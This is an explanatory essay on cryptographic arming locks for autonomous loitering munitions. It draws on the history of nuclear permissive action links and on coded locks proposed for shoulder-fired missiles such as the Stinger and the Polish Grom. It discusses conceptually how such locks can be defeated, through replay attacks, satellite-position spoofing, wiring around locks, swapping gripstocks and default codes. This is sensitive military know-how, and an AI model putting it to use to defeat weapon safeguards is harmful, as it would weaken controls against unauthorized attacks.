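# Cryptographic arming locks for conventional autonomous munitions

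## What an arming lock is and what it would have to stop

An arming lock is a device in a munition that blocks arming until it has checked an authorization. Arming is the step that makes the fuze able to set off the warhead. The best-known arming locks are the permissive action links (PALs) in American nuclear weapons, each of which keeps its weapon inert until someone enters a code held by higher authority. A newer question is whether similar locks could keep autonomous conventional munitions, which find and attack targets on their own, from attacking without a current order from a human.

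Suppose an army owns 10,000 loitering munitions, which are armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves in striking a target. Each flies at 30 metres per second for up to 60 minutes, so it can cover up to 108 km. An officer sends one to attack military vehicles in a valley. Enemy jamming then cuts the drone's radio link by drowning the signal in noise. Shortly afterwards, the officer learns that an aid convoy has entered the valley and withdraws the order, but the withdrawal never reaches the drone. Ten minutes later, the drone has flown another 18 km and still has the original order in memory when its camera picks up a truck. What should stop it from attacking?

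The officer cannot stop the attack while the link is down. The drone's software might, if its programmers included a rule to hold fire whenever the link fails, but the same software picks the targets, and a fault in it could also disable that rule. An arming lock would be a separate barrier that kept the warhead inert unless the lock found a valid order, whatever the targeting software computed. Its protection would still depend on what it checks. If it checked only that the officer had given the order, it would open in this case, because she had.

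Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, starts from nearly the same situation. He separates legal authority, which only commanders and operators have, from the software's "permission state", the set of actions it can execute without fresh human input. He worries about what happens when the link briefly returns or the weapon gets one clean position fix. If the first good reading restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Oktenli proposes that permissions shrink immediately and return only after sustained evidence, independent confirmation or new operator input. He offers this as a design rule and reports no trial of it.

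The fleet of 10,000 is hypothetical, but its size fits the direction of US policy. On September 30, 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes the move as part of a shift from costly platforms to cheap autonomous ones.

### Autonomy and use control

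As their makers describe them, most loitering munitions are under closer control than the drone over the valley. A 2023 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reported that most manufacturers describe an operator who watches the flight over a two-way datalink and must authorise the use of force.

An autonomous munition is one that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human action. This definition follows *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition. The American categories depend on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the machine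 is, so the same drone can move from one category to the other with a change of orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, made by the American firm Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack.

These definitions may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also announces the update, but no new text appears to be public yet.

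The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack; Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists that supposed rule among the myths about American policy. The directive also requires that a weapon either break off or get further operator input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. An arming lock would build part of that last requirement into hardware.

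Such a lock would still allow autonomous attacks. An officer could authorise attacks on military vehicles in one valley for the next twenty minutes, and while that command was current, the drone could find and attack a truck with no one watching. The lock would prevent an attack after the twenty minutes had passed or outside the valley.

Arming locks are a form of use control, the technical means that keep anyone without authority from using a weapon. Use control is distinct from safety.

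### Safety and security

Safety devices prevent accidents, while security devices have to resist an adversary who wants to defeat them. For accidents, engineers can set a maximum probability of failure and test against it. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, limits the chance of premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, before the arming signals arrive, and to one in a million in an accident such as a crash or a fire. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an adversary, because a thief doesn't act at random the way lightning does. He looks for the one input that works and then tries it on every weapon he can reach.

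American warheads contain a switch called a stronglink, which gives very good protection against stray current but does not stop someone who knows how to close it. It closes only on a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. The Department of Defense chapter explains that the pattern signals human intent and cannot be stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who compiled a page on PALs at Columbia University, writes that modern versions take 24 bits and lock up at the first wrong one, so a random string has about one chance in 17 million of closing the switch. But the pattern is usually unclassified, and anyone who has read it can enter it correctly at the first attempt. Bellovin treats the lack of secrecy as good evidence that the pattern is not part of a security mechanism.

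The same holds for a drone's ordinary fuze. It may stay safe until it senses a proper launch, but a captor who launches the drone properly will meet that condition.

### Keys, signatures and replay

A lock that has to resist people needs a secret. Designers normally put the secret in a key, which is a long number, rather than in the workings of the lock. The simplest way to use a key is as a password that opens the lock for anyone who enters it. This is weak over radio, because anyone who overhears the password can attach it to their own order.

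A shared-key authentication code is calculated from both a secret key and the text of the order. The command post and the munition hold the same key. The post runs the order and the key through a mathematical function, which yields a short string, and transmits the order with that string. The munition repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. An enemy who alters even one digit of the order cannot work out the matching string without the key, which is never broadcast. But a munition that can check these codes can also produce them. If all 10,000 munitions share one key, anyone who extracts it from a single wreck can forge orders for the other 9,999.

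A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The commander keeps a private key, which makes the signature, and every munition can hold a public key, which checks it. In a toy example, suppose that a fixed, public procedure converts the order "munition 4071 may attack vehicles in the valley until 14:20" to the number 4. The commander's private key is 7. She raises 4 to the seventh power to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as her signature. The munition holds the public key, 3, and the same divisor, 33. It raises 16 to the third power to get 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4, which matches the order. If an enemy changed 14:20 to 18:20, the procedure would produce a different number, say 5, and the signature 16 would not match.

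With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key from 3 and 33. Real systems of this type use a divisor of about 600 digits, and no one has shown a practical way to work out the private key from one that large. Someone who opens a captured munition finds only the public key, which can check orders but can't create them.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly this message, but not that the message is new. In a replay attack, the enemy records a genuine signed order and broadcasts it again later. The signature check succeeds because the order is unaltered. The order above is vulnerable because "until 14:20" has no date, so the order could be reused every day. The commander can date her orders, or number them so that the munition rejects any number it has already seen. Alternatively, the munition can transmit a random number that she must include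 in her signed reply. Dating requires the munition to have a clock, numbering requires a memory, and the random number requires a working link, which a cheap drone may lack under jamming.

### What makes a command current

A current human command is an order that a person with authority gave for this munition and this task, and that has not expired or been withdrawn. An order can fail any one of these five conditions while meeting the other four.

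1. *A human issued it.* A signature shows only that someone or something used the key. A program with access to the key would produce an identical signature.
2. *That person had authority.* The lock needs a list of whose keys count, and for what. A supply clerk's signature may be perfectly genuine and should still arm nothing.
3. *It names this munition.* Without a serial number inside the signed text, an order for one drone would serve for all 10,000.
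4. *It covers this task and place.* The drone has to establish where it is, usually from satellite signals. An enemy can replace these with false ones that the receiver accepts, a practice called spoofing.
5. *It is still in force.* The order must carry a time limit that has not run out, and no revocation may have followed. Revocation means withdrawing an authorization before it expires.

The drone over the valley holds an order that passes the first four tests but fails the fifth. Its lock cannot detect the failure because the link is down and the revocation cannot reach the drone. The lock could still enforce a time limit using only a clock. This is the main reason for building the lock around an authorization token, a short signed message that permits a named munition to arm within stated limits of time, place and task.

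A token's limits can also become outdated before the token expires. Oktenli argues in the Modern War Institute article that an old token should not "float forward" once the target track, the navigation fix or the software version behind it has changed. This requirement is stricter than the five tests. It ties the human order to the machine's own sensor readings, which helps keep the order current but creates a weakness if an enemy can disturb those readings.

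### Four failures to prevent

The oldest worry is that someone will steal a munition from a depot, or recover one that landed intact, and use it against its former owners. A closely related worry is that a soldier with lawful custody of the weapon will fire it without permission. Bellovin's Columbia University page lists terrorists with stolen bombs, deranged American officers, and allies with their own plans for weapons under joint agreements as the people PALs were supposed to guard against. They all fall under the two failures that drove the earlier locks, in which someone not authorized to use the weapon has physical possession of it.

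An attacker who forges a command can work from a distance, and the soldier or machine obeys the false order in good faith. At a 1976 congressional hearing, Admiral Gerald Miller was asked how people down the chain of command could tell a presidential order from an impostor's. He answered, in testimony that Bellovin reproduces, that a coded authentication accompanied the order and that this prevailed "almost to the weapon itself". Authentication codes and signatures are good at distinguishing real orders from forged ones, as long as the keys stay secret.

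The fourth failure is a machine that acts without its order, or after the order has lapsed. It involves no theft or forgery, and in the case of the valley the order was once entirely proper. Preventing this failure is a new demand on arming locks, since a nuclear warhead does not search for targets and so never posed the problem in this form.

Evidence collected by Just Security indicates that some munitions can already keep operating without a link. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target chosen by the operator after losing the connection. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to choose and attack targets without an operator. The evidence is weaker for the Turkish Kargu-2. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya without a data connection, which led some analysts to call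 it fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes that. None of these cases is a documented attack after an order was withdrawn, but they show that cutting the link no longer guarantees that a munition will not attack.

### Always and never

Nuclear engineers use "always/never" to mean that weapons must always work when called upon and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. This explanation comes from *Always/Never*, a documentary announcement by Sandia National Laboratories, which developed PALs. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, restate the phrase as a computer security policy that always lets authorized people launch and never lets anyone else do so.

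The two halves conflict because any check that can block a false order can also block a true one. Suppose that each of the five tests wrongly rejects one valid order in a hundred, and that these errors are independent. A valid order then passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, and about 490 of the 10,000 munitions stay inert when their commander needs them. With one error in a thousand, the number falls to about 50. Looser checks make the lock more likely to open without a valid order. If that happens on one flight in 10,000, and every munition in the fleet flies once, the chance of at least one such opening is about 63 percent.

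Armed forces take the first kind of error very seriously. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a US Strategic Command instruction for measuring the probability that crews receive a valid message and complete every action needed to commit a nuclear weapon. An order that fails to get through therefore counts against the system just as a crew's failure to carry it out does. For conventional weapons, the Department of Defense directive says that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A stray loitering munition can kill several people, which is terrible but far less destructive than a nuclear detonation, while a drone that will not arm may leave a platoon without its only defence. An army will probably tolerate much less delay and difficulty from a lock on such a weapon than from one on a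 nuclear weapon.

Jamming makes the conflict sharper, because if a lost link keeps the lock closed, an enemy can create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. Oktenli raises this objection in his Modern War Institute article and replies that leaving full authority in place "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would let the drone keep navigating, tracking and relaying data but not attack. The drone would still be useful, but it could not attack the people under the jammer, so much of the objection stands. Loading a time-limited order before launch would let the drone attack without a link, but a withdrawn order would stay usable until it expired. If the order covered the whole flight, that could take an hour, in which the drone could fly 108 km. A five-minute order cuts the distance to 9 km, but the drone then needs a new order twelve times an hour from an operator whose signal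 the enemy is trying to jam.

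## How permissive action links lock nuclear weapons

The United States developed permissive action links to solve a custody problem. By 1960 it had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, for allied pilots and missile crews to use if the Soviet Union invaded. American law left the decision to use them to the president, and American soldiers guarded the weapons. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

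At a German airbase, Agnew's group found fighter-bombers ready to take off with nuclear bombs attached, guarded by one 18-year-old American with a carbine. The president's control over those bombs depended on this sentry. Agnew asked him what he would do if the German pilots ran out and took off without permission. In Agnew's recollection, which Burr (2014) published for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the sentry was unsure and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. In another version, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew corrected him.

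Agnew proposed a better barrier in a 1961 memo. A small coded receiver in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, with a cable running to a connector on the outside, would keep the arming circuits disconnected until someone entered the right code. Agnew may not have been the first to think of this. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* mentions evidence that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had the idea in 1957 or 1958, though the Joint Committee also claimed the idea.

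### Kennedy's order

President Kennedy stopped sending further weapons to the allies after reading the committee's report. When he allowed deliveries to resume, one of his conditions was that the locks get top priority. On June 6, 1962, he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House issued the order as National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), usually called NSAM 160.

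Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out five possible programs. The smallest would have covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, at a cost of about $3 million. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected it to cost about $23 million and to be complete by August 1964.

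Wiesner also asked what the locks were for, and he listed four aims in rising order of technical difficulty:

1. to stop a single deranged person;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that had seized them by force.

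He thought the available equipment would probably stop the deranged individual and would deter the troops. It could not fully protect a seized weapon, because engineers had not yet developed a mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. Sandia's first lock for the Jupiter would have held up for only two to four hours against an intruder who could dismantle the warhead, a delay that is useful on a guarded base but of little use elsewhere.

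In this plan, Wiesner specified no lock hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear missile, because of its size and because troops might carry it close to the front. A loitering munition is also small and might be carried close to the front.

### Where the lock sits and how it resists attack

The internal workings of PALs remain secret, although their general principles are easier to find. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) admits that after several years of research he still knows nothing definite about the internal workings.

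The designer has to put the lock on a step that every route to detonation must go through. A lock on the control panel would be useless if a thief could bypass the panel. Agnew's receiver interrupted the arming circuits, so a locked weapon also stayed unarmed, which made it less dangerous in an accident than an armed weapon with a lock on its trigger would be.

The lock must also be difficult to reach. The first PALs were simple attachments to a weapon's circuits. Designers soon recognized that someone might wire around them, so they buried later versions deep inside the weapon. According to Bellovin, some early models even carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual, a protection that works only while the manual stays secret. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls finding in 1961 that the manuals and training courses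 Sandia supplied to the armed services described weapon circuits in extreme detail. He considered this an Achilles heel.

In 1961, engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory began working on a system that would ruin the weapon if anyone tampered with the lock, rather than trying to build a lock that no one could break. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and Sandia later adapted the concept. In the more advanced PALs, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass leaves the weapon inoperative until the factory rebuilds it. Two outside experts wrote in 1987 that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed to be unable to detonate such a weapon without the code, though no public test supports that belief.

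Sandia also kept PALs separate from the safety devices described earlier because, as Stevens explains, the two should close at different times. Both are open switches in the arming circuits, but a PAL should close soon after the authorization arrives, so that the weapon is ready, while a safety switch should close as late as practicable, once the weapon is irrevocably committed to its target.

Readiness sometimes took priority over safety. One model of the B61 bomb needed a safety signal that the ageing F-4 aircraft could not send in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to enter it together with the PAL code. The Air Force instead bypassed the safety switch, leaving bombs on peacetime alert without one of their two safeguards against accidental detonation.

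Opening the lock early is acceptable when people remain with the weapon. A bomber crew carrying unlocked bombs can still turn back if it hears that the order has changed. The drone over the valley has no crew, so a lock that opened at launch and never checked again would not have protected the aid convoy.

### From mechanical locks to CAT F

The letters in the table stand for categories of PAL. Published accounts differ on some details. Some give CAT A five digits, and CAT C may have been only a late model of CAT B.

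| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Later versions let two people hold half the combination each |
| CAT A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
| CAT B | 4 digits | For bombs; crews could work it from the cockpit, relock the weapon and change its code |
| CAT C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the weapon |
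| CAT D | 6 digits | Accepted several codes, including codes for training, for disabling the weapon and for opening a group of weapons |
| CAT F | 12 digits | Similar to CAT D, with a longer code and at least some electronic parts |

Rekeying a lock means changing the code it accepts. Without rekeying, a crew that had once received the code could open the weapon for the rest of the weapon's life. The group codes of CAT D let headquarters open one group of weapons with a single transmission while the others stayed locked. This avoided having to transmit a long list of individual codes in the middle of a war, without relying on one shared code that would open every weapon if it leaked.

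Twelve digits are enough for a PAL code because someone guessing it has to enter each guess into the weapon, which counts the mistakes. Digital signatures use 600-digit numbers because an attacker can test guesses at a signature key on his own computer, as fast as it will run.

A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the code is random and a thief never repeats a guess, his chance of finding it within k tries is k in a million, because he has tried k of the million equally likely codes. Ten tries give him one chance in 100,000, against one in 1,000 for a four-digit code.

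Much of the lock's security comes from the limit on tries. Without it, a thief making one guess every ten seconds could try every four-digit code in 28 hours and every six-digit code in 116 days. Trying every twelve-digit code would take over 300,000 years.

Sharing one code across a large fleet also increases what an enemy gains from a correct guess. Suppose an enemy captures 100 drones that each allow ten tries at a six-digit code. If the fleet shares one code, he can try 1,000 different guesses and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the code for every drone. If each drone has its own code, his chance of unlocking at least one is almost the same, but a success will probably give him only a single drone.

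The limit also lets anyone who can enter codes disable the weapon by entering wrong ones. This hardly matters on a guarded base, but an enemy might be able to disable a drone from a distance if it accepted codes by radio.

### The code and the order

The enabling code is the number that opens the lock, but it does not prove that anyone has ordered an attack. An authorization message shows the crew that a valid order has come from the president or someone acting for him. The coded authentication that Admiral Miller described to Congress in 1976 is part of this message.

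According to Bellovin, the card that the president carries holds authorization codes but no PAL codes. He adds that President Carter's card once went to the cleaners and that the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. Someone who found either card still could not have unlocked a weapon with it. The PAL codes are more widely distributed, and air bases hold them in encrypted form. Bellovin hypothesizes that the authorization message could carry the key that decrypts them, so that a genuine order would also let its recipients unlock the weapons.

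He also considers whether the authorization could carry a digital signature. One difficulty is that the radio link to submerged submarines carries only about one bit a minute. A 600-digit signature is about 2,000 bits long and would take more than 33 hours to arrive. A prototype PAL using public-key cryptography existed by the late 1980s but never entered service.

A weapon can be unlocked before its use is authorized. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, crews unlocked the PALs in their weapons before takeoff, and a separate coded switch prevented release until an authorization code arrived. An order can also pass every check even if its senders have no authority to give it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman intercontinental missile, told Burr that two crew members, who had no such authority, could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force.

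A PAL code therefore shows only that someone knows a number. It does not expire, and it does not specify a target or task. The authorization token described earlier would combine the code and the order in one message that the munition itself verifies.

### Slow adoption

In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority. Even so, an installation schedule that the Department of Defense (1964) sent to the White House in July 1964 listed requirements up to 1966, well past Wiesner's target date.

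During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, four months after Kennedy's order, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

Some of the obstacles were mundane. Stevens recalls that the PAL equipment Sandia's engineers took to Washington for demonstrations weighed about 25 pounds, including the controller and batteries. In Europe, the batteries and their chargers began to fail, and Sandia sent two engineers to fix them. The engineers' presence also eased the resentment of officers who took the locks as an accusation.

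During a conflict between two NATO members in 1974, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still lacked PALs. Installing the rest took another two years. Even then, many of the devices were crude, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

Most Navy weapons did not have PALs. A weapon at sea is hard to steal and has no foreign custodian, and a submerged submarine might not receive the code when needed. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. By 1997, it had added a use control system to its submarine missiles, according to Bellovin.

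### The eight zeros

Blair claimed that the U.S. Air Force's Strategic Air Command set all the Minuteman launch codes to 00000000 and left them unchanged until 1977 because it feared that the codes might be unavailable in a war. If so, every launch crew knew the code.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confuses two devices. A PAL is part of the warhead and sits inside its tamper-resistant barrier. The code in Blair's story belonged to a launch control on the missile. The difference matters if someone removes the warhead, because the launch control stays with the missile. The timing also fits Bellovin's reading. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision on PALs for that missile until officials had considered a feasibility report.

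Bellovin repeats Blair's claim about the eight zeros in slides from two months later, and writes that the zeros do not particularly surprise him, given how much the Pentagon worried about a malfunction that would prevent a launch. The Air Force has denied the claim, telling a congressional committee that eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman. That may not settle the matter, since a crew can set a code without ever using it to enable a missile. If Blair is right, the hardware was sound, but the commanders defeated it through their choice of code. An army that distrusted the locks on its drones could do the same by setting a default code.

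### Why the military came round

The services had opposed PALs from the start. Officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and they feared that a faulty lock or a missing code would leave them with weapons they could not use. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. On missing codes, Wiesner replied that commanders could always release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness they already had. The name "permissive action link" was itself a concession, meant to sound less restrictive than the original, which Stevens gives as "prescribed action link" and Bellovin as "prohibited action link".

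The generals changed their minds about PALs because the weapons had to be kept near the front. Bellovin explains that NATO planned to stop a Soviet armored attack near the West German border with short-range nuclear weapons, so forward units had to hold them, and the attack might overrun those units within hours. The Soviets could capture the weapons, or a desperate junior officer might fire one. A PAL guarded against both, so commanders could spread the weapons out near the front without giving up control over their use. Spreading them out also made them harder to destroy in a single strike.

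So the Joint Chiefs' argument was at least partly wrong. A lock can make a single weapon slightly less ready and still make the whole force more useful, if it lets commanders put weapons in places they would otherwise consider too risky. But Stevens remembers that officers in Europe were still hostile to a senior Pentagon official in 1968 because of his connection with PALs.

### Which conditions a cheap drone lacks

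PALs protected weapons that were few, costly, guarded and hard for a thief to fire without unlocking them. Cheap drones lack these four advantages to varying degrees.

Nuclear weapons were few enough that specialists could manage the codes and Sandia could send engineers when the batteries failed. An army that uses up thousands of drones a month would have to supply codes or keys to the replacements just as quickly.

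An expensive lock is acceptable on a nuclear warhead, but even a modest one takes a noticeable share of the price of a drone worth a few thousand dollars. This disadvantage has shrunk since the Davy Crockett, because a small chip can now check a code that once required a box of equipment. The chip must still control a physical break in the firing chain, and the part that makes the break must meet fuze standards.

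Nuclear weapons are guarded, so a lock that holds for four hours may be enough if soldiers will arrive within one hour. No guards are coming for a drone that lands intact behind enemy lines, so its captors can work on it for months.

The most serious difference is that a nuclear weapon is harder to fire by other means than a drone's warhead. A nuclear weapon produces its yield only if its parts work together very precisely, so a PAL that damages a few of them can leave a thief unable to detonate it. A drone's warhead contains ordinary explosive. Ruining the drone's electronics may stop a captor from launching it, but he might still replace the fuze and use the explosive in something else.

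## Coded locks on exported missiles

Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles have more in common with cheap drones than nuclear bombs do. One soldier can carry one, armies own them in large numbers, and their warheads use ordinary explosive. Researchers have worked out coded locks for these missiles in more detail than for any other conventional weapon. The locks would normally block the launch, because the missile's fuze arms only in flight.

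The interest in locks comes from missiles that governments lost control of. In the 1980s, the United States gave Afghan groups fighting the Soviet army several hundred Stingers, a type of man-portable air-defence system (MANPADS). After the Soviet withdrawal it offered $100,000 or more for each missile but bought back only a few dozen, according to Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015), a study by Gregory Tarr. In 2011, Libyan rebels looted the largest stockpile of MANPADS in any country that did not make them.

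Even one stray missile can threaten an airliner. In 2002, two nearly hit an Israeli airliner as it left a Kenyan airport. Matt Schroeder, who researches the arms trade, says this attack finally got governments to act, and urged producing countries to study launch locks. The main alternative was to put anti-missile equipment on airliners. The US Department of Homeland Security estimated that this would cost $43 billion over twenty years for about 3,600 American aircraft, or nearly $12 million each.

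In 2003, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export controls, agreed to "implement technical performance and/or launch control features" in newly designed missiles. Each state has to do so only as the technology becomes available to it, and the features should not make the missile less effective for its legal user, so a reluctant government can easily justify leaving them out. Most producing countries, including the United States, introduced no new model over the next decade, and in 2015 Tarr concluded that apparently no missile in service had a secure lock.

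### A message that the missile needs

To fire a Stinger, a soldier attaches a reusable handle with a trigger, called a gripstock, to the launch tube. He then inserts a battery, which lasts 45 seconds and also cools the missile's heat-seeking sensor. Trained operators can activate the missile, track an aircraft and fire in about ten seconds, so a lock must either open almost at once or receive authorization beforehand.

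Tarr describes a lock with three parts. A device outside the weapon takes a code or key and holds encrypted data. A cable or radio link carries the data into the weapon, where an internal component decrypts it and activates the missile.

The simplest internal component would check the code and then send the launcher an approval signal. A thief could wire around it, as with the first PALs, and send the signal himself. Tarr therefore suggests that the component's message contain information the missile needs to hit anything. It might specify how steering commands correspond to the fins, how strongly the missile should correct its course, or when the proximity fuze should set off the warhead. A thief who wired around this lock might still launch the missile, but it would probably miss.

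How well this works depends on how much the thief has to guess. Suppose the secret is only which of four steering signals goes to which fin, and whether each signal is reversed. The signals can be matched to the fins in 24 ways and the reversals set in 16, which gives 384 arrangements. An engineer with the missile on a bench might need very few attempts, because he can watch how each fin moves. The data should also differ from missile to missile, like any code or key.

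The idea is harder to apply to a small drone. A Stinger's guidance is specialized, but someone who captures a drone might replace its flight computer with a commercial one and never need the missing data.

Tarr leaves open what should happen after repeated wrong codes. The missile could blow itself up on the spot, but then an honest mistake would waste an expensive weapon. If it stays intact, a thief gets another chance to break the lock. It could also launch without guidance, but then it might hit bystanders.

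### Where to put the lock

One of the four locations Tarr considers for the lock is the friend-or-foe unit, a radio on the operator's belt that sends an identification request to an approaching aircraft. At present the unit only sounds a tone if the aircraft is friendly, and the operator can ignore the tone and fire.

| Location | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | Close to the guidance system, where disrupting one signal would be enough | Little spare room; added parts affect weight, balance and reliability, and need expensive testing |
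| Gripstock | On recent Stingers it already sends software to the missile, so it could send faulty guidance if authorization fails | Has no power to run a clock between uses |
| Battery | Engineers could easily make it fail after a set period | Fighters can improvise another power source |
| Friend-or-foe unit | Soldiers already reload its codes every few days | The missile can fire without it, so designers would have to modify the gripstock to require it |

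The objection to the battery is that militants had already revived old missiles with improvised ones, although Tarr knew of this only for Soviet SA-7-type missiles, whose batteries contain no coolant. An electronic handshake, in which the gripstock checks that the battery is genuine, would make improvised batteries harder to use.

Putting the lock in the gripstock rather than the missile saves money because armies buy fewer gripstocks than missiles. But the missile must be designed to work only with gripstocks that have the lock, or a thief will attach one that doesn't.

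### Fifteen minutes for a position, 45 seconds of power

A lock could also restrict a missile to one region by using satellites to check the missile's position. But the receiver in a missile fresh from its case has no data on where the satellites are. Tarr estimates that it would need about 15 minutes to download this data and find its position, which is twenty times the life of the battery. A receiver that someone has switched on every day needs about 30 seconds. One that runs continuously needs almost no time, but it also needs an extra battery that soldiers have to charge and inspect.

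His 15-minute figure relies on a specification from 1996. Many modern receivers get a first position in about half a minute under open sky. That would still leave the operator only about 15 seconds to track the aircraft and fire.

Tarr thinks a workaround could be more practical. Staff at a field maintenance facility would check the missile's location every few days and load a "valid until" date. At launch, the lock would use the satellites only as a clock and compare the current time with that date. He expects the time signal to arrive within a millisecond, which is too optimistic for a receiver that doesn't know the date. GPS satellites broadcast the week number only once every 30 seconds, so the lock might use most of the battery waiting for it.

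An expiry period of a few days is a compromise between security and speed. Tarr considers batteries that would expire after one to five years, but these could leave a stolen missile usable for a long time. Requiring a new code for every launch would take too long when a hostile aircraft is approaching. Soldiers already take the friend-or-foe unit back to headquarters every few days for new codes, and they could use the same equipment to renew the missile's expiry date. The army would still have to run a system for issuing and protecting the codes. A system developed around 1995 to manage nuclear weapon codes needed fourteen custom software and hardware tools.

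An expiry date set days ahead would not have helped the aid convoy in the valley, because the drone's flight would have ended before that date.

The CIA seems to have worked on a lock that limited both where and when a missile could be fired. WikiLeaks published documents about the project, called Protego, in 2017 and suggested that it was for missiles on aircraft. *Harry Potter and the Not-So-Smart Proxy War* (Wetzels, 2019) argues that it was for shoulder-fired missiles. Wetzels thinks an open switch keeps the missile's tracking signal from reaching the gripstock. According to Security Affairs, the missile can launch only if it is inside its permitted area, has a valid satellite position, and is still within its operational period. If it leaves the area or the mission ends, the system erases the keys that the launch message depends on. Wetzels could not tell whether anyone ever fielded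 the system.

### Start codes on the Polish Grom

Poland had exported missiles with coded locks years before Tarr wrote. In 2007, it sold Georgia 100 Grom missiles, a Polish design derived from the Soviet Igla, together with 16 gripstocks. Polish officials inspected the Georgian storage site after delivery and found it secure. During Georgia's war with Russia in August 2008, Georgian troops fired many of the missiles and abandoned others on the battlefield, where Russian forces may have taken them.

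Ukrainian forces recovered a gripstock and two launch tubes from this sale in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, after fighting in 2014 or 2015. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the War in Ukraine* (2021) traced them through their serial numbers. When the organization asked Poland about them in 2018, the government replied that Grom missiles have "individual starting codes to prevent their use by unauthorized users". The reply appeared in an endnote to the report. The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* describes the codes as apparently the first confirmed lock on a weapon of this kind.

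The Donbas find shows that a buyer with approved storage can still lose locked missiles, but not whether the codes stopped anyone from using them. One tube held a missile but had no battery. The other had a battery but no missile, which led The War Zone to ask how easily someone could bypass the lock. Somebody probably fired the missing missile. It may have been a Georgian soldier with the right code in 2008, although it isn't obvious why anyone would then have carried the empty tube to Ukraine. If a separatist fired it, he may have used a leaked code rather than bypassed the lock. The unfired missile is no better evidence that the lock worked, because it couldn't have been launched without a battery.

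A 2014 video suggests one possible bypass. It shows Ukrainian forces displaying a Grom launch tube, made in 2007 and reportedly seized from separatists, with a Russian gripstock designed for the Igla. The specialists who described the video in Small Arms Defense Journal had seen no source stating that this gripstock works with the Grom, but they would not have been surprised if it did, given the two missiles' common origin. If it works, and if the Grom's lock is in the Polish gripstock, a captor could bypass the code by swapping gripstocks. Neither condition is established, and The War Zone could not determine how the lock works beyond the need to enter a code.

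The Grom therefore doesn't quite refute Tarr, who had written about secure locks. But its codes were in service for 14 years before the public heard of them, so a lack of public reports in this field is weak evidence that such locks don't exist.

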